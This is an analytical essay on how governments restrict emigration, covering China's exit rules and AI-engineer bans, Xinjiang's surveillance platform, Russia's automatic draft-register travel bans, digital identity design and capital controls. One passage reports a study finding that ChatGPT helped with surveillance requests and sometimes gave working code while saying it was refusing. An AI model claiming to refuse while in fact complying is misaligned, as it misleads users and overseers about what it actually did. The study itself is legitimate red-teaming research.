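Governments still often use crude methods to control who can leave or return. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, found in *No Way In or Out* (2024) that at least 55 governments restrict the movement of people they regard as threats. The report describes four tactics: banning travel, withholding or confiscating passports, refusing consular services and revoking citizenship. A government can keep someone in by banning her from travelling or denying her a passport, while a person abroad who loses her citizenship or can't renew her passport may be unable to come home. None of these tactics requires AI, and a border officer can enforce a travel ban with a list of names.

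China restricts travel abroad both by broad category and by individual ban. In 2002 it began to let most citizens apply for a passport with little more than an identity card, replacing a procedure that included a political examination. It never extended the simpler system to residents of Tibet, Xinjiang and 13 Tibetan or Hui prefectures. According to Human Rights Watch, applicants there can wait several years, and in 2016 the Xinjiang authorities also confiscated the passports they had already issued. Police now apply a milder version of this approach in places they associate with fraud, where they demand extra paperwork from applicants.

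Employers hold many passports too. Senior officials have long had to hand theirs in and ask for them back before each trip. Human Rights Watch found that the practice now extends to lower-level public employees, including staff at schools, universities and hospitals. The government says this prevents corruption and leaks of state secrets. A teacher who wants a holiday in Thailand therefore has to tell her employer first, which gives the state some of the information that an exit visa application would.

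Individual bans can have ordinary causes. The Chongqing government's *Prohibited Exit Situations* (June 2026) lists criminal suspects, people in unsettled civil cases whom a court has ordered to stay, and people who owe wages to workers. Many democracies also take passports from criminal suspects. China's exit law, in force since 2013, goes much further by letting central government departments ban anyone whose departure they think may endanger national security or interests.

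### State Council Order No. 841

On 15 September 2026 China brought in new exit and entry rules, State Council Order No. 841. Sinocism's bilingual text, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), gives three grounds on which officials may stop a citizen from leaving.

| Ground for the ban | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or for crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
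| Unlawful or criminal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A central government department, or the government of the person's home province | Six months to three years after returning to China |
| Breaking export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another central government department | No fixed term |

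The order also requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary for clients of the law firm Han Kun, argue that this makes border control more predictable. On their reading, the order does not require people in general to get approval before travelling, and officials may not ban anyone solely because of their occupation or employer.

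But officials need not notify the person if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". This exception could cover many of the cases in which notice matters most, since someone who does not know about a ban can hardly appeal against it. The Chinese writer Feng Zhenghu, in an essay translated by Cowhig (2026), warns students and employees based abroad about coming home for a visit. They may not learn that they cannot leave until they reach the port on their way out, and they may never get the full reasons.

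Human Rights Watch objects more broadly that the order gives officials sweeping powers to bar people on "ill-defined" security grounds, according to IANS's *China's new decree imposing exit restrictions on nationals, foreigners sparks concern* (2026). Song and Guan are right that the order adds a procedure the earlier law lacked, but the technology ground requires only that a violation "may" endanger security, and a government department decides whether it does. This is hard to reconcile with the UN Human Rights Committee's demand for precise criteria and limited discretion.

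The order also affects people who face no ban. Immigration officers may demand documents and electronic data to check why someone is travelling, and may stop a person who gives false information. Song and Guan expect officers to compare passport use, travel histories and household registration across databases, which would make a second passport harder to hide. Agencies that help clients with travel documents must register with the authorities and report unlawful attempts by public officials or soldiers to obtain foreign residence or nationality. Foreign firms may not offer these services inside China.

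The order worried many people to whom its grounds were unlikely to apply. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) describes a Beijing resident who felt no panic until warnings about 15 September filled his social media. Such fear may keep some people at home and persuade others to leave early. It is too soon to know how often officials will use the new powers, and bans imposed without notice will be hard to count.

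### AI engineers as people worth holding

China was already restricting travel by leading AI specialists before the order took effect. Since early 2026, top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). Such limits had previously applied mostly to heads of state-owned companies, researchers in sensitive fields and some leading academics.

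Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company, for about $2 billion seems to have increased the government's concern. Beijing later made Meta undo the deal. In March 2026, while the purchase was under dispute, the authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), a note from a Japanese export-control centre, says that Order No. 841 gives such bans a clear legal basis.

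By September the limits had extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report of 28 September cited in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The report relied on unnamed sources, who said the authorities planned to cover more people over time. It did not describe a blanket ban, and it is unclear whether the rule applies to the families of all restricted staff. A likely purpose is to give executives who travel a reason to come back.

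These controls are hard to reconcile with Song and Guan's reading of the order, under which a person's job alone cannot justify a ban. An engineer who must ask permission for every trip may not have broken any export rule. The government may be relying on the older national security clause or on pressure through employers. Someone refused permission informally may have no written decision to challenge.

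East Germany kept doctors because it needed their work. When an AI engineer leaves for an American company, her country loses her work too, but the company also gains knowledge that may help it overtake her old employer, and training a replacement can't undo that. The more a government thinks its power depends on AI, the more reason it has to hold the few people who know how to build the best systems. This probably doesn't apply to ordinary software engineers with modest savings, whose departure few officials would notice.

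China's restrictions on leaving may later apply to a student who becomes very good at AI. Bloomberg's report, as InternetUA relates it, suggests that the restrictions could force ambitious specialists to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. A student with an offer from a foreign university would then have good reason to accept it before officials notice her.

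## Surveillance before departure

A government that wants to choose who leaves has to know who is thinking of leaving. East Germany mostly waited for people to apply. To find out sooner, a state has to infer this from what people do while they prepare, such as renewing a passport, selling a flat or calling a cousin abroad much more often than usual.

Officials need data about these acts. They have to link the records that concern the same person, then apply a rule or a statistical score that picks out likely leavers. An officer or an automatic process then has to act on the resulting list. Even a very good scoring method achieves little if the records are wrong or nobody acts on the results.

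### The Xinjiang platform

Police in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with a large Uyghur population, ran the best-documented system of this kind. Their Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathered data on everyone in the region and alerted officers to people who seemed suspicious. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app in early 2018 and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineer it. The resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes the menus and instructions in the app. The researchers had no password and could not see the central system, so they learned more about what officers had to do than about how the platform flagged people.

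The data came from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity records and devices that detect nearby phones. Officers entered more by hand during home visits and street stops. The app had a separate setting for registering people who travel abroad, and residents who applied for a passport had to give a voice sample. The authorities tied the app's data to each person's national identity number, which made the records easy to link.

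Several of the platform's flags concerned travel.

| What the platform flagged | What officers had to do |
|---|---|
| Moving out of one's registered home area | Find out where the person went, why and with whom |
| Being abroad "for too long" | Question the person or relatives about the trip and any contacts abroad, and check the person's phone |
| Having a relative who left the country three days ago, or who has been away for over 30 days, six months or a year | Ask why and when the relative left and whether they are in touch, and record phone, vehicle and bank details |
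| Irregularities in the passport or immigration status of people returning from abroad | Unclear, except that some officials could assign the case to a colleague |

When a checkpoint flagged someone, officers could receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. Some people ended up in prisons or political education camps. Others could not leave their home district, enter public places or leave China. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Ehmet came out of a camp in 2017 and found that his identity card set off an alarm at checkpoints when he tried to leave his area. The local police refused him permission to travel, though he eventually got out of the region. The authorities often gave people no notice of these restrictions and no way to appeal. Chinese law sets no limit on how long a citizen may stay abroad, so someone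 could become "overdue" without breaking any rule. It is unclear how often a travel flag, rather than something else in a person's file, led to detention.

Most of these flags concerned people who had already left the country or the relatives they had left behind. The platform could register a departure within days, but none of the flags Human Rights Watch describes was for planning to leave. The authorities had little need to predict departures because they had confiscated residents' passports in 2016. Questioning relatives probably still discouraged people from leaving, since anyone who got out could expect the police to visit their parents.

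The technology was also simpler than officials claimed. Much of the platform seems to have worked by fixed rules, such as one telling officers to investigate when a car's driver is not its registered owner. Running the platform took an enormous amount of labour. The authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and monitor households, and one of them lamented that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness from keeping up with the platform's demands.

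### What AI adds

Newer AI could do much of this work. Officers in Xinjiang had to ask people about their relatives abroad and type in the answers. Speech recognition and translation can turn a recorded phone call into searchable text, even in a language that few officers speak.

AI may help governments link records more in countries that have no universal identity number, or have one that many offices don't use. Software can match records by comparing names, addresses and photographs, even if two clerks spelled a name differently.

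Linking often means using information that people gave for another purpose. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform, American number-plate readers and British police vans with live face recognition. It identifies the use of administrative data for policing and political punishment as one of the features that let such systems serve repression. These features appear in democracies as well as autocracies, though in different combinations. The evidence comes from public documents about partly secret systems, so it shows how misuse happens better than how often. The danger is the same as with the Dutch population register, but searching the records now takes far less effort.

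A fixed rule for flagging people who plan to leave catches only the signs its author thought of. A statistical model trained on data about past emigrants can find combinations of events that preceded departure, perhaps a language course followed by the early repayment of a loan. Language models can also interpret messages, so they might detect that a family is saying its goodbyes even if nobody mentions a border or a visa.

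The response can become automatic too. In Xinjiang, a flag often led to a visit from an officer, but a computer can move a passport application to the end of the queue without anyone looking at it. Rules that require a human check may not help much, since Sania and colleagues find that such oversight can become meaningless when users don't follow the rules. Steinert (2022), in *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*, argues from East German county data that surveillance leads some autocracies to imprison fewer people, because they know better whom to target and can use quieter methods. Withholding a passport would be one such method.

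### Language models as surveillance tools

In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. It attributed the accounts to China. According to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain 2026), the tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and report them to the Chinese authorities. Its operators also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements. They were interested in protests abroad, not in people at home who might leave, and ChatGPT mostly helped with programming and paperwork for the surveillance.

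Hussain and Nicholas Vincent then tested how much ChatGPT would help anyone who asked. Between March and May 2026, they made 55 plain requests on its public website for help with tasks such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing face-recognition code. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance on 33 of them. They read every answer and found that ChatGPT sometimes gave detailed instructions or working code even when it said it was refusing.

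The requests were chosen to cover many kinds of surveillance, so 33 out of 55 is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT would help a typical user. A helpful answer is also not the same as a working system in a police station. The help probably matters least to China, which has plenty of engineers, and most to a ministry with only a few programmers. Such a ministry could also run a model on its own computers, where no company could ban its account. There seems to be no public evidence so far of a government using a language model to find people who plan to emigrate.

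### Face recognition and protest

There is better evidence on whether AI surveillance changes what people do, but it concerns protest rather than emigration. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government purchasing contracts. In about 28,000 of these contracts, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make face-recognition AI. In 2018, one municipal police department ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

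Local security agencies bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Something else might have raised both unrest and purchases, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest they could attribute to local weather, which affects whether people gather. The estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Police forces that had bought AI later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks.

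Beraja and colleagues tested whether the purchases worked by comparing how much weather that favoured unrest affected places with different amounts of police AI. They could not simply compare levels of unrest, because the most troubled places bought the most AI. Where the police had built up one standard deviation more AI, the weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller. Where they had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect was about half as large. Cameras without AI made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, so the result is unlikely to mean only that well-run places were calmer.

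The reduction of a quarter is somewhat uncertain, because it is significant only at the 10 per cent level in the simplest version of the analysis. The study also measures protests, demands and threats that reached the news, and has no data on emigration. Protesters have to show their faces in public, but people planning to emigrate can do most of the work at home. Face recognition is probably more useful against them once they reach a station or an airport. Other governments may be able to buy it, because Chinese firms that won police contracts after unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting.

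### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 100,000 secretly plan to leave. Its government has a classifier, a program that sorts people into likely leavers and everyone else. The program flags 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, and the program is much better than any known to exist for this purpose.

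The classifier flags 90,000 planners and 499,000 of the 49.9 million people who have no such plan, so only about 15 per cent of its flags are right. Planners are rare, at one adult in 500, so a 1 per cent error rate among everyone else produces most of the flags. For nine flags in ten to be right, that rate would have to fall to about 0.02 per cent.

Governments have tried to pick out a few people from populations of this size. Hussain cites SKYNET, a US National Security Agency programme that analysed the communications records of 55 million people to estimate who might have links to terrorism.

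Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what the government does with the list. Let q be the share of flags that are right, B the government's gain from stopping a real planner, and L its loss from treating someone else the same way. Acting on every flag pays off when

q × B > (1 − q) × L

If q is 0.15, L must be less than about 18 per cent of B. Arrests would usually fail this test, because the police would have to hold and question 589,000 people, most of whom did not intend to leave. The economy would lose their work, and their families would have a new reason to hate the government.

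Delaying a passport for three months burdens the government very little and mostly hurts the applicant, who may blame ordinary bureaucracy. The chance that someone plans to leave is 1 in 500 before they are flagged and roughly 1 in 7 afterward, which is high enough for the government to decide whose applications to delay.

Some governments care so little about wrongful detention that they will arrest people on weak grounds. Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that authorities in Xinjiang held up to a million people in political education camps, many of them for lawful behaviour. An official instruction there was that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken".

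A government that wants to predict who will leave also has good reason to wait until people apply for a passport, because a larger share of its flags will then be right. Suppose all 100,000 planners apply, along with 998,000 other people, 2 per cent of the rest of the population. If the classifier still wrongly flags 1 per cent of those without a plan, about 90 per cent of its flags are right. That error rate is too optimistic, because people who want a passport for a holiday look more like emigrants than people who never travel do. But even if the classifier wrongly flags 10 per cent of the applicants without a plan, 47 per cent of its flags are right, three times the share when it screens the whole population.

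### Bad records, bribes and open borders

A real classifier would have to learn from poor records. Human Rights Watch interviewed a woman from Xinjiang, whom it calls Aylin. Her mother told an official on the phone that she had had her number for 11 years. He accused her of lying and said it was seven. Frightened, she accidentally hung up, then got a new SIM card with her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin abroad. The official trusted the record, though it is unclear which figure was right.

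The platform also had gaps. When it lost track of someone, officers had to find out why, and one reason they could select was that the person had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch points out that a platform connected to police systems elsewhere in China would presumably already have had this information.

The government also seldom finds out whether its forecasts of departure were right. If it delays an applicant's passport and she stays at home, officials may count this as a success even if she only wanted a short holiday abroad. A model trained on such cases would learn to repeat its own mistakes.

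Corrupt officials could also weaken the system, though there is little evidence on how often this happens with AI surveillance. A clerk who can delay a passport can demand a bribe to issue it. In the illustration, wrongly flagged people outnumber real planners by more than five to one, and many of them would pay to clear their names. But the Xinjiang app recorded officers' locations and scored their performance, which helped their superiors control them. Fully automatic decisions would stop clerks from selling approvals, but anyone who can edit the list could still take bribes.

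A state that can't stop people at the border also gains little from knowing that they plan to leave. East Germany secured its border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still leave fairly easily through the divided city of Berlin. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that about 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961. After the Berlin Wall went up, emigration fell to about 0.1 per cent of the population a year. A passport delay can hold back a software engineer who needs a visa and a flight, but it does little to stop a low-wage worker who can walk into the next country and find work there without papers.

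### Stasi spying and the people who left

Surveillance can also give people a reason to leave. If one in ten of the 499,000 people wrongly flagged in the illustration decided to leave as a result, 49,900 more people would be planning to go, more than half as many as the government caught.

Lichter and his co-authors looked for lasting effects of this kind in East Germany. In the 1980s the Stasi had about 175,000 unofficial informers, roughly 1 per cent of the population, who reported on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. Some counties had many more informers per head than others, partly because the Stasi's regional offices chose different strategies.

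In an earlier draft with the same title, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016) found that heavily watched counties lost more people once it became possible to leave. For each standard deviation of extra spying, a county's population fell by a further 1.2 per cent in 1989, a large effect given that the average county lost 1.5 per cent. The number of informers made no difference to population earlier in the 1980s, when few people could move. The gap between heavily and lightly watched counties stayed about the same through the 1990s, then widened from 2001 to 2009.

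The 2019 revision makes this result less certain. It follows individuals from the county where they lived in 1989 and finds that spying had no significant effect on whether they later moved away. Because this test covers migration after reunification in 1990, it doesn't rule out the extra departures of 1989. The finding is consistent with the gap staying flat in the 1990s. It is harder to reconcile with the gap widening after 2001, although births and deaths also change a county's population.

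The results on trust and work are more reliable because they appear in both versions. In the 2019 revision, one standard deviation of extra spying reduced monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People also trusted strangers less. Low pay and a lack of work are common reasons to leave a place, so spying could drive people away long after it ends, but the evidence that it did is mixed.

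The 2016 draft suggests that such effects do not depend on the surveillance technology. But its data cover only human informers, and much of the harm may have come from learning that a friend or colleague could be one. Surveillance by software involves no such betrayal, and someone who never finds out that a program has read her messages has less to resent, at least until she notices consequences such as repeated passport delays.

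## Digital identity and automatic travel bans

Police in Xinjiang had to follow up their flags one household at a time. A government can avoid most of that work if an ordinary event, such as a draft summons or an unpaid debt, automatically triggers a travel ban that is enforced through border computers. This requires a digital identity system, a state-run or state-approved electronic record that proves who someone is and lets them use services or travel.

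### How a register stops a traveller

Suppose a clerk at a military office enters a man's summons into a database. The software automatically changes his status to "barred" and sends the updated list of barred people to the border service. At the airport, an officer scans his passport, sees the status and turns him away. The officer didn't decide whether to bar him, and the clerk may not have been thinking about travel. If the summons was a mistake, neither is likely to notice.

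The databases need a connection and a common identifier, such as a passport number, but they don't need AI. Russia, whose system works much like this, ordered the link between its defence ministry and border service in 2024 for 40.9 million roubles (about $462,000), according to Meduza (2024). That price doesn't include the registers themselves, but it is still very little for a country of Russia's size.

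The border service's list is a copy, and the Russian contract gives no update schedule beyond "periodically". If the copy is updated every T hours and a man reaches the border h hours after his ban, with h less than T, the chance that the guards can't yet see the ban is (T − h)/T. With a daily update and a six-hour journey, he has a 75% chance of getting through. The same delay can cause guards to stop a man whose ban has just been lifted.

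### Russia's register of summonses

Russian conscription used to depend on paper summonses. The lawyer Ivan Pavlov told DW that an official had to find a recruit and hand him the summons, so a man could often avoid service by living away from his registered address. When the government set out to call up about 300,000 men in September 2022, hundreds of thousands of Russians went abroad, according to RFE/RL's *'Leave As Soon As Possible'*.

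A Russian law of 14 April 2023 removed the need to find a man in order to serve him a military summons. *Electronic call-up notices and other amendments to the law on military duty*, a summary by the Russian law firm Pepeliaev Group, describes two linked registers. One holds military records and draws on data from the police, the tax service, courts, the pension fund, schools and hospitals, without asking for consent. Employers must report changes within five days. The other lists summonses. If the enlistment office doesn't know whether a summons reached a man, the law treats it as delivered seven days after it appears in that register.

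The military register then draws up a travel ban automatically. The ban has no maximum length and lasts until the man reports. If he still hasn't appeared 20 days after the date on the summons, he can also lose the right to drive, borrow money or register property. He may appeal, and the authorities must answer within five days, which may be too late for someone about to travel.

Accounts differ on whether the ban starts only after the seven days have passed. Pepeliaev Group dates the ban from delivery, while *Delivery of conscription summonses*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), dates it from the day the summons enters the register. The later cases fit the second reading better, which leaves a man no time to see the summons and leave the country before the ban starts.

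The rollout was slow. The summons register began tests in September 2024 and was officially in full operation by May 2025, but by the end of October 2025 the lawyer Artem Klyga had recorded electronic summonses in only 20 regions. The Bell, a Russian business publication, had pointed out that the law would depend on a unified database connected to other government services, and the old draft records were in poor shape. In November 2024, when men were receiving messages that threatened travel bans, a group that helps them knew of no ban in force. "Their goal is to make you panic", it wrote in a post quoted by The Moscow Times (2024).

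The first reported refusal came in September 2025. IStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025) describes a 28-year-old whom border guards stopped a few days after he received a summons. The Movement of Conscientious Objectors, a Russian group that helps men avoid service legally, had doubts about the case because his papers didn't name the enlistment office behind the ban.

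### The men turned back in 2026

Russians had been able to get around the ban by leaving through Belarus, because they could usually cross that border without a check. In April 2026 guards there took a man from St Petersburg off his transport. He tried again by train, which nobody checked, and reached Minsk. Airport officers there refused to let him board a flight to Tbilisi and, two days later, one to Yerevan. His summons and travel ban had appeared in the register together, and nobody gave him a written explanation. Meduza's *St. Petersburg man barred from leaving Russia after receiving draft notice* (2026) takes this account from the Movement of Conscientious Objectors, which heard it from the man. A spokesperson for Belarus's border committee then confirmed the main point, saying that the two countries share a "common database" and that anyone with a ban should take it up with Russia,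 according to The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026).

The largest set of reports comes from Idite Lesom ("Get Lost"). *Anti-War NGO Reports Rise in Forced Enlistments Across Russia* (Tubridy, 2026) explains that the group helps Russian men avoid military service. Of the 73 conscripts who contacted it between 18 and 31 August after trying to cross the border, 50 had got out and 23 had not. *Призывники стали жаловаться на невозможность выехать из России* (The Moscow Times' Russian service, 2026) tells several of their stories.

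One man, stopped at a Moscow airport, says he never received a summons and learned of the ban only at the border. Another, from Novosibirsk, found out about his summons after officers had refused to let him leave. His enlistment office cancelled the restriction, but two days later the border system still showed it and he missed a second flight. A third checked the register before flying to Yerevan and found no ban. Officers told him there was one, and when he looked again a few minutes later, it had appeared. Slow copying between databases could explain the last two cases, though an official may instead have entered the third man's ban while he stood at the desk.

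A fourth man, who had lived in Indonesia for several years, came home for a two-week visit and couldn't leave. EUAA's *Electronic military register* notes that the border service automatically tells enlistment offices when a man enters Russia. Nobody has shown that such a notification caused his ban, but visiting home has become riskier.

These numbers don't give a refusal rate. Russia planned to conscript about 120,000 men in the autumn of 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia plans to conscript 120,000 men into military service this fall* (2026), and the 73 callers are a tiny and unusual group by comparison. A man who leaves without trouble has little reason to contact Idite Lesom, which would make refusals look too common. But men who ask for advice first may choose better routes than those who don't, which would make refusals look too rare. Outsiders also can't check the men's accounts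 against the register. The accounts do establish that the ban now works at some airports but doesn't stop everyone, since one man crossed the land border into Kazakhstan while the register showed his ban.

Errors in the register can stop people from leaving even if they did what the state asked. The Ukrainian news agency UNN, relaying Idite Lesom's account in *В России начали ограничивать выезд запасников за границу* (2026), reports that a 24-year-old reservist from Rostov region answered a summons in November 2025, but the register recorded that the "citizen did not appear". His enlistment office restricted his travel on that basis, and he found out at passport control in Krasnodar. The restriction seems to have been the office's decision rather than an automatic one.

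The ban can also keep a man from getting a passport. prm.ua, a Ukrainian outlet relaying The Moscow Times, reports that a 25-year-old applied for one online and was refused two weeks later because of a restriction in the military register. Contesting such a restriction through someone else has also become harder. Rights groups cited in Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won’t certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026) say that some notaries in Moscow and the Samara region won't certify a power of attorney to deal with the enlistment office unless the man proves he has no pending summons.

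An automatic ban gives people a reason to leave before it applies to them. When the law passed in 2023, Pavlov's advice was "to leave as soon as possible". PBS News' *Some Russians flee country, citing Ukraine war draft fears* (2026) reports new departures this year amid rumours of another mobilisation. Vladimir Putin has called the rumours "complete nonsense". Draft boards now work all year, as Галустян reports in *С 1 октября стартует осенний призыв* (2026), so men can no longer count on being safe for part of the year.

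### What AI would add

There seems to be no public evidence that these bans use AI. The register matches identity numbers and applies a fixed rule, which has been enough to stop people. In August 2026 Russia's transport ministry proposed that airlines and railways report each completed trip within 15 minutes. Experts quoted in Meduza's *Russia moves to give security services near-real-time access* (2026) expected investigators to use this data to follow suspects, but doubted it would be needed for mobilisation, since the automatic ban already restricts the men concerned.

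AI would help enforce travel bans where exact matching fails. A man's second passport has a different number and may spell his name differently or give another name, but his face is the same. Software that compares faces could catch him, but it would also sometimes match the wrong person. If an airport compares 100,000 travellers a day with a list of barred people, and the software wrongly matches one innocent traveller in 10,000, officers will stop about ten innocent people every day. A search by passport number makes hardly any such mistakes.

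AI can also find people who never come near a border. In April 2023 Moscow's military commissar, Maxim Loktev, said that the city's video surveillance would help to locate conscripts. A government could also use a model to estimate who is likely to flee and automatically bar them from leaving before any summons is issued. That would be a larger change than faster matching, because the traveller would have no event to dispute, such as a summons or a court judgment.

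### Depositors, debtors and daughters

In April 2022, several rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, when depositors went to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money, the health codes on their phones turned red. A red code was supposed to mark a risk of Covid-19. It kept its holder off trains and out of public buildings and could lead to quarantine.

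Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors found that officials had arranged red codes for 1,317 depositors, of whom 446 had come to the city and 871 had only scanned one of its codes from elsewhere. The inspectors punished five officials. People chose the targets, so this was not an automatic ban, but every station and doorway that checked codes then enforced their choice regardless of the reason. Because the depositors wanted to protest, the red codes blocked voice rather than exit. China stopped requiring health codes for travel between regions in December 2022.

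Since 2013, China's Supreme People's Court has published a blacklist of debtors who, in the courts' view, evade judgments they could obey. Airlines and railways check buyers' identity numbers against the list and refuse to sell them flights or high-speed train tickets. By mid-2019, the courts had counted about 27 million blocked attempts to buy air tickets and 6 million to buy high-speed train tickets. One debtor can account for many attempts, so the number of people blocked is much smaller.

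The blacklist has a respectable purpose, because a judgment is worth little to a creditor if the debtor can ignore it. The courts said that about 4.4 million listed debtors had paid by mid-2019. People can also get off the list, and in 2024 the courts reported more removals (about 2.82 million) than new entries (about 2.46 million). A formal exit ban requires a separate order, but a debtor who can't buy a plane ticket has already lost most of the practical ways to go abroad.

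In Saudi Arabia, a woman's permission to travel depended on a male relative. Through the interior ministry's Absher app, which also handles traffic fines and passport renewals, a man could allow his wife or daughter to travel, limit her to a single trip or withdraw his permission. He could also get a text message when she used her passport. The app had about 11 million users in early 2019, when American politicians pressed Apple and Google to remove it from their stores. Saudi law had long given men this power, and Absher made it quicker to use than the earlier paper forms. The app also made it easier for women to travel without a guardian's consent. Several told journalists that they had escaped by taking a guardian's phone and approving their own journeys.

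A reform in August 2019 let women aged 21 and over obtain passports and travel without a guardian's consent. Guardians still use the app to control permission for younger dependants. Human Rights Watch has warned that they can also report an adult woman as absent from home, which may lead the police to bring her back. Once the law changed, the software needed only a small change, which the government could reverse just as easily.

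### What digital records do for people who leave

Lacking paper documents can also keep people from leaving. A family whose house has burned down may have no birth certificates, and the office that could replace them may be across a front line. In 2021, Ukraine made the passport in its Diia app legally equal to the paper one within the country. After the full-scale Russian invasion, many refugees arrived in Poland with little besides a phone, and from July 2022 Poland gave them an electronic residence document in its own government app, mObywatel. However, Ukraine also forbids most men of fighting age to leave and stops many of them at the border.

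A digitally signed diploma lets a hospital abroad confirm that a nurse's university issued it, even if the university no longer answers letters. The hospital may still not accept Syrian or Afghan training as equal to its own country's. Since 2017, the Council of Europe has offered a qualifications passport for refugees with no usable papers, which assessors issue after an interview and a review of any surviving evidence. It is not a licence to practise, but getting one doesn't require the home government's help.

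The evidence that digital systems reduce bribery is less encouraging for passports than for the Andhra Pradesh smartcards. Online applications should help, since a clerk who never meets the applicant has fewer chances to demand money. But Bangladesh introduced electronic passports in 2020, and in a 2023 household survey by Transparency International's Bangladeshi branch, about 86 per cent of those who had used passport services reported corruption. Applicants still needed a police check, which an officer could delay to get a bribe. The government abolished the check in early 2025, which probably did more to reduce this kind of bribery than electronic passports had.

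Digital systems could also help people who have no paper documents. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. India's Aadhaar, which gives residents a number tied to their fingerprints and irises, allowed an approved "introducer" to vouch for someone without documents. But the agency that runs it disclosed in 2015 that only about 219,000 of the first 840 million numbers, or 0.03 per cent, had been issued this way. Nearly everyone else already had papers, though Aadhaar may have given them a more useful form of identity.

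### Who can cancel an identity, and who can watch it

In a centralized digital identity system, a bank or border officer sends a person's ID number to a government server, which confirms or rejects it. The server can record who asked and when, and the government can change the answer at any time.

The main alternative keeps a signed credential on the person's phone. A passport office writes a statement of details such as the person's name and date of birth, and signs it with a secret key. When a hotel asks for proof, the phone sends the statement, and the hotel's software checks the signature with the office's public key. The software can store that key in advance, so the passport office doesn't need to learn that the hotel asked. The chip in a modern passport uses the same method.

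The holder can also show only part of the document. The office signs a scrambled value, or hash, for each fact rather than the fact itself, and computes each hash from the fact and a random number. To prove her nationality, the holder reveals only that fact and its random number, and the hotel recomputes the hash. But if she uses the same signature in two places, the two can compare records and recognise her. Phones can prevent this by using each credential only once or by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a valid signature exists without revealing it.

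Cancellation is harder to design well, because people lose phones and thieves use them. In a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, the issuer publishes a list with one bit, a 0 or a 1, for each credential. The list has at least 131,072 places, which take up only 16 kilobytes before compression, so a hotel can download all of it and the issuer can't tell which guest the hotel is checking. The issuer can still cancel a critic's credential by changing its 0 to a 1.

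| Design | Can the issuer see each use? | Can the issuer cancel it? |
|---|---|---|
| Query to a government server | Yes | Immediately |
| Signed credential with a shared status list | Not from the download alone | When checkers next download the list |
| Signed credential that expires after a few weeks | No, but it sees each renewal | By refusing to renew it |
| Signed credential valid for years, with no status check | No | Not until it expires |

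The last design best protects a dissident from her government, but it also gives a thief the most time to use a stolen credential. The European Union chose a compromise in a 2024 regulation, which requires each member state to offer its residents an identity wallet by the end of 2026. Users decide which facts to show, and issuers are not allowed to track where they show them, but states can revoke credentials.

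None of these designs prevents a government from stopping travellers at its own border. The government can order airport officers to query its server regardless of what a traveller has on her phone, and the Minsk case shows that a friendly neighbour may query it too. A credential that works without the issuer is more useful once its holder has reached a country that does not cooperate with her government. Its usefulness there, like that of the Nansen passport, depends on how widely other governments accept it.

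## Moving savings abroad under financial monitoring

Someone who crosses the border with a valid passport may still have to leave most of her savings behind. The share she can take with her, called s in the rough rule for deciding whether to leave, depends on how much money her government lets people take out and how much of the rest it can find.

### How capital controls work and where they leak

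Capital controls take several forms. A quota caps how much foreign currency a person may buy each year. An approval rule requires a bank or an official to check what the money is for. Some governments tax purchases of foreign currency. Others make exporters sell the dollars they earn for local money, which gives the central bank a supply to ration. Banks do most of the enforcement, since a saver normally needs a bank to turn local money into dollars. About 90 per cent of the International Monetary Fund's members had some restriction on cross-border flows in 2019, according to Ledger Insights' *IMF*. Most were minor, but 21 countries, all emerging or developing economies, had extensive restrictions.

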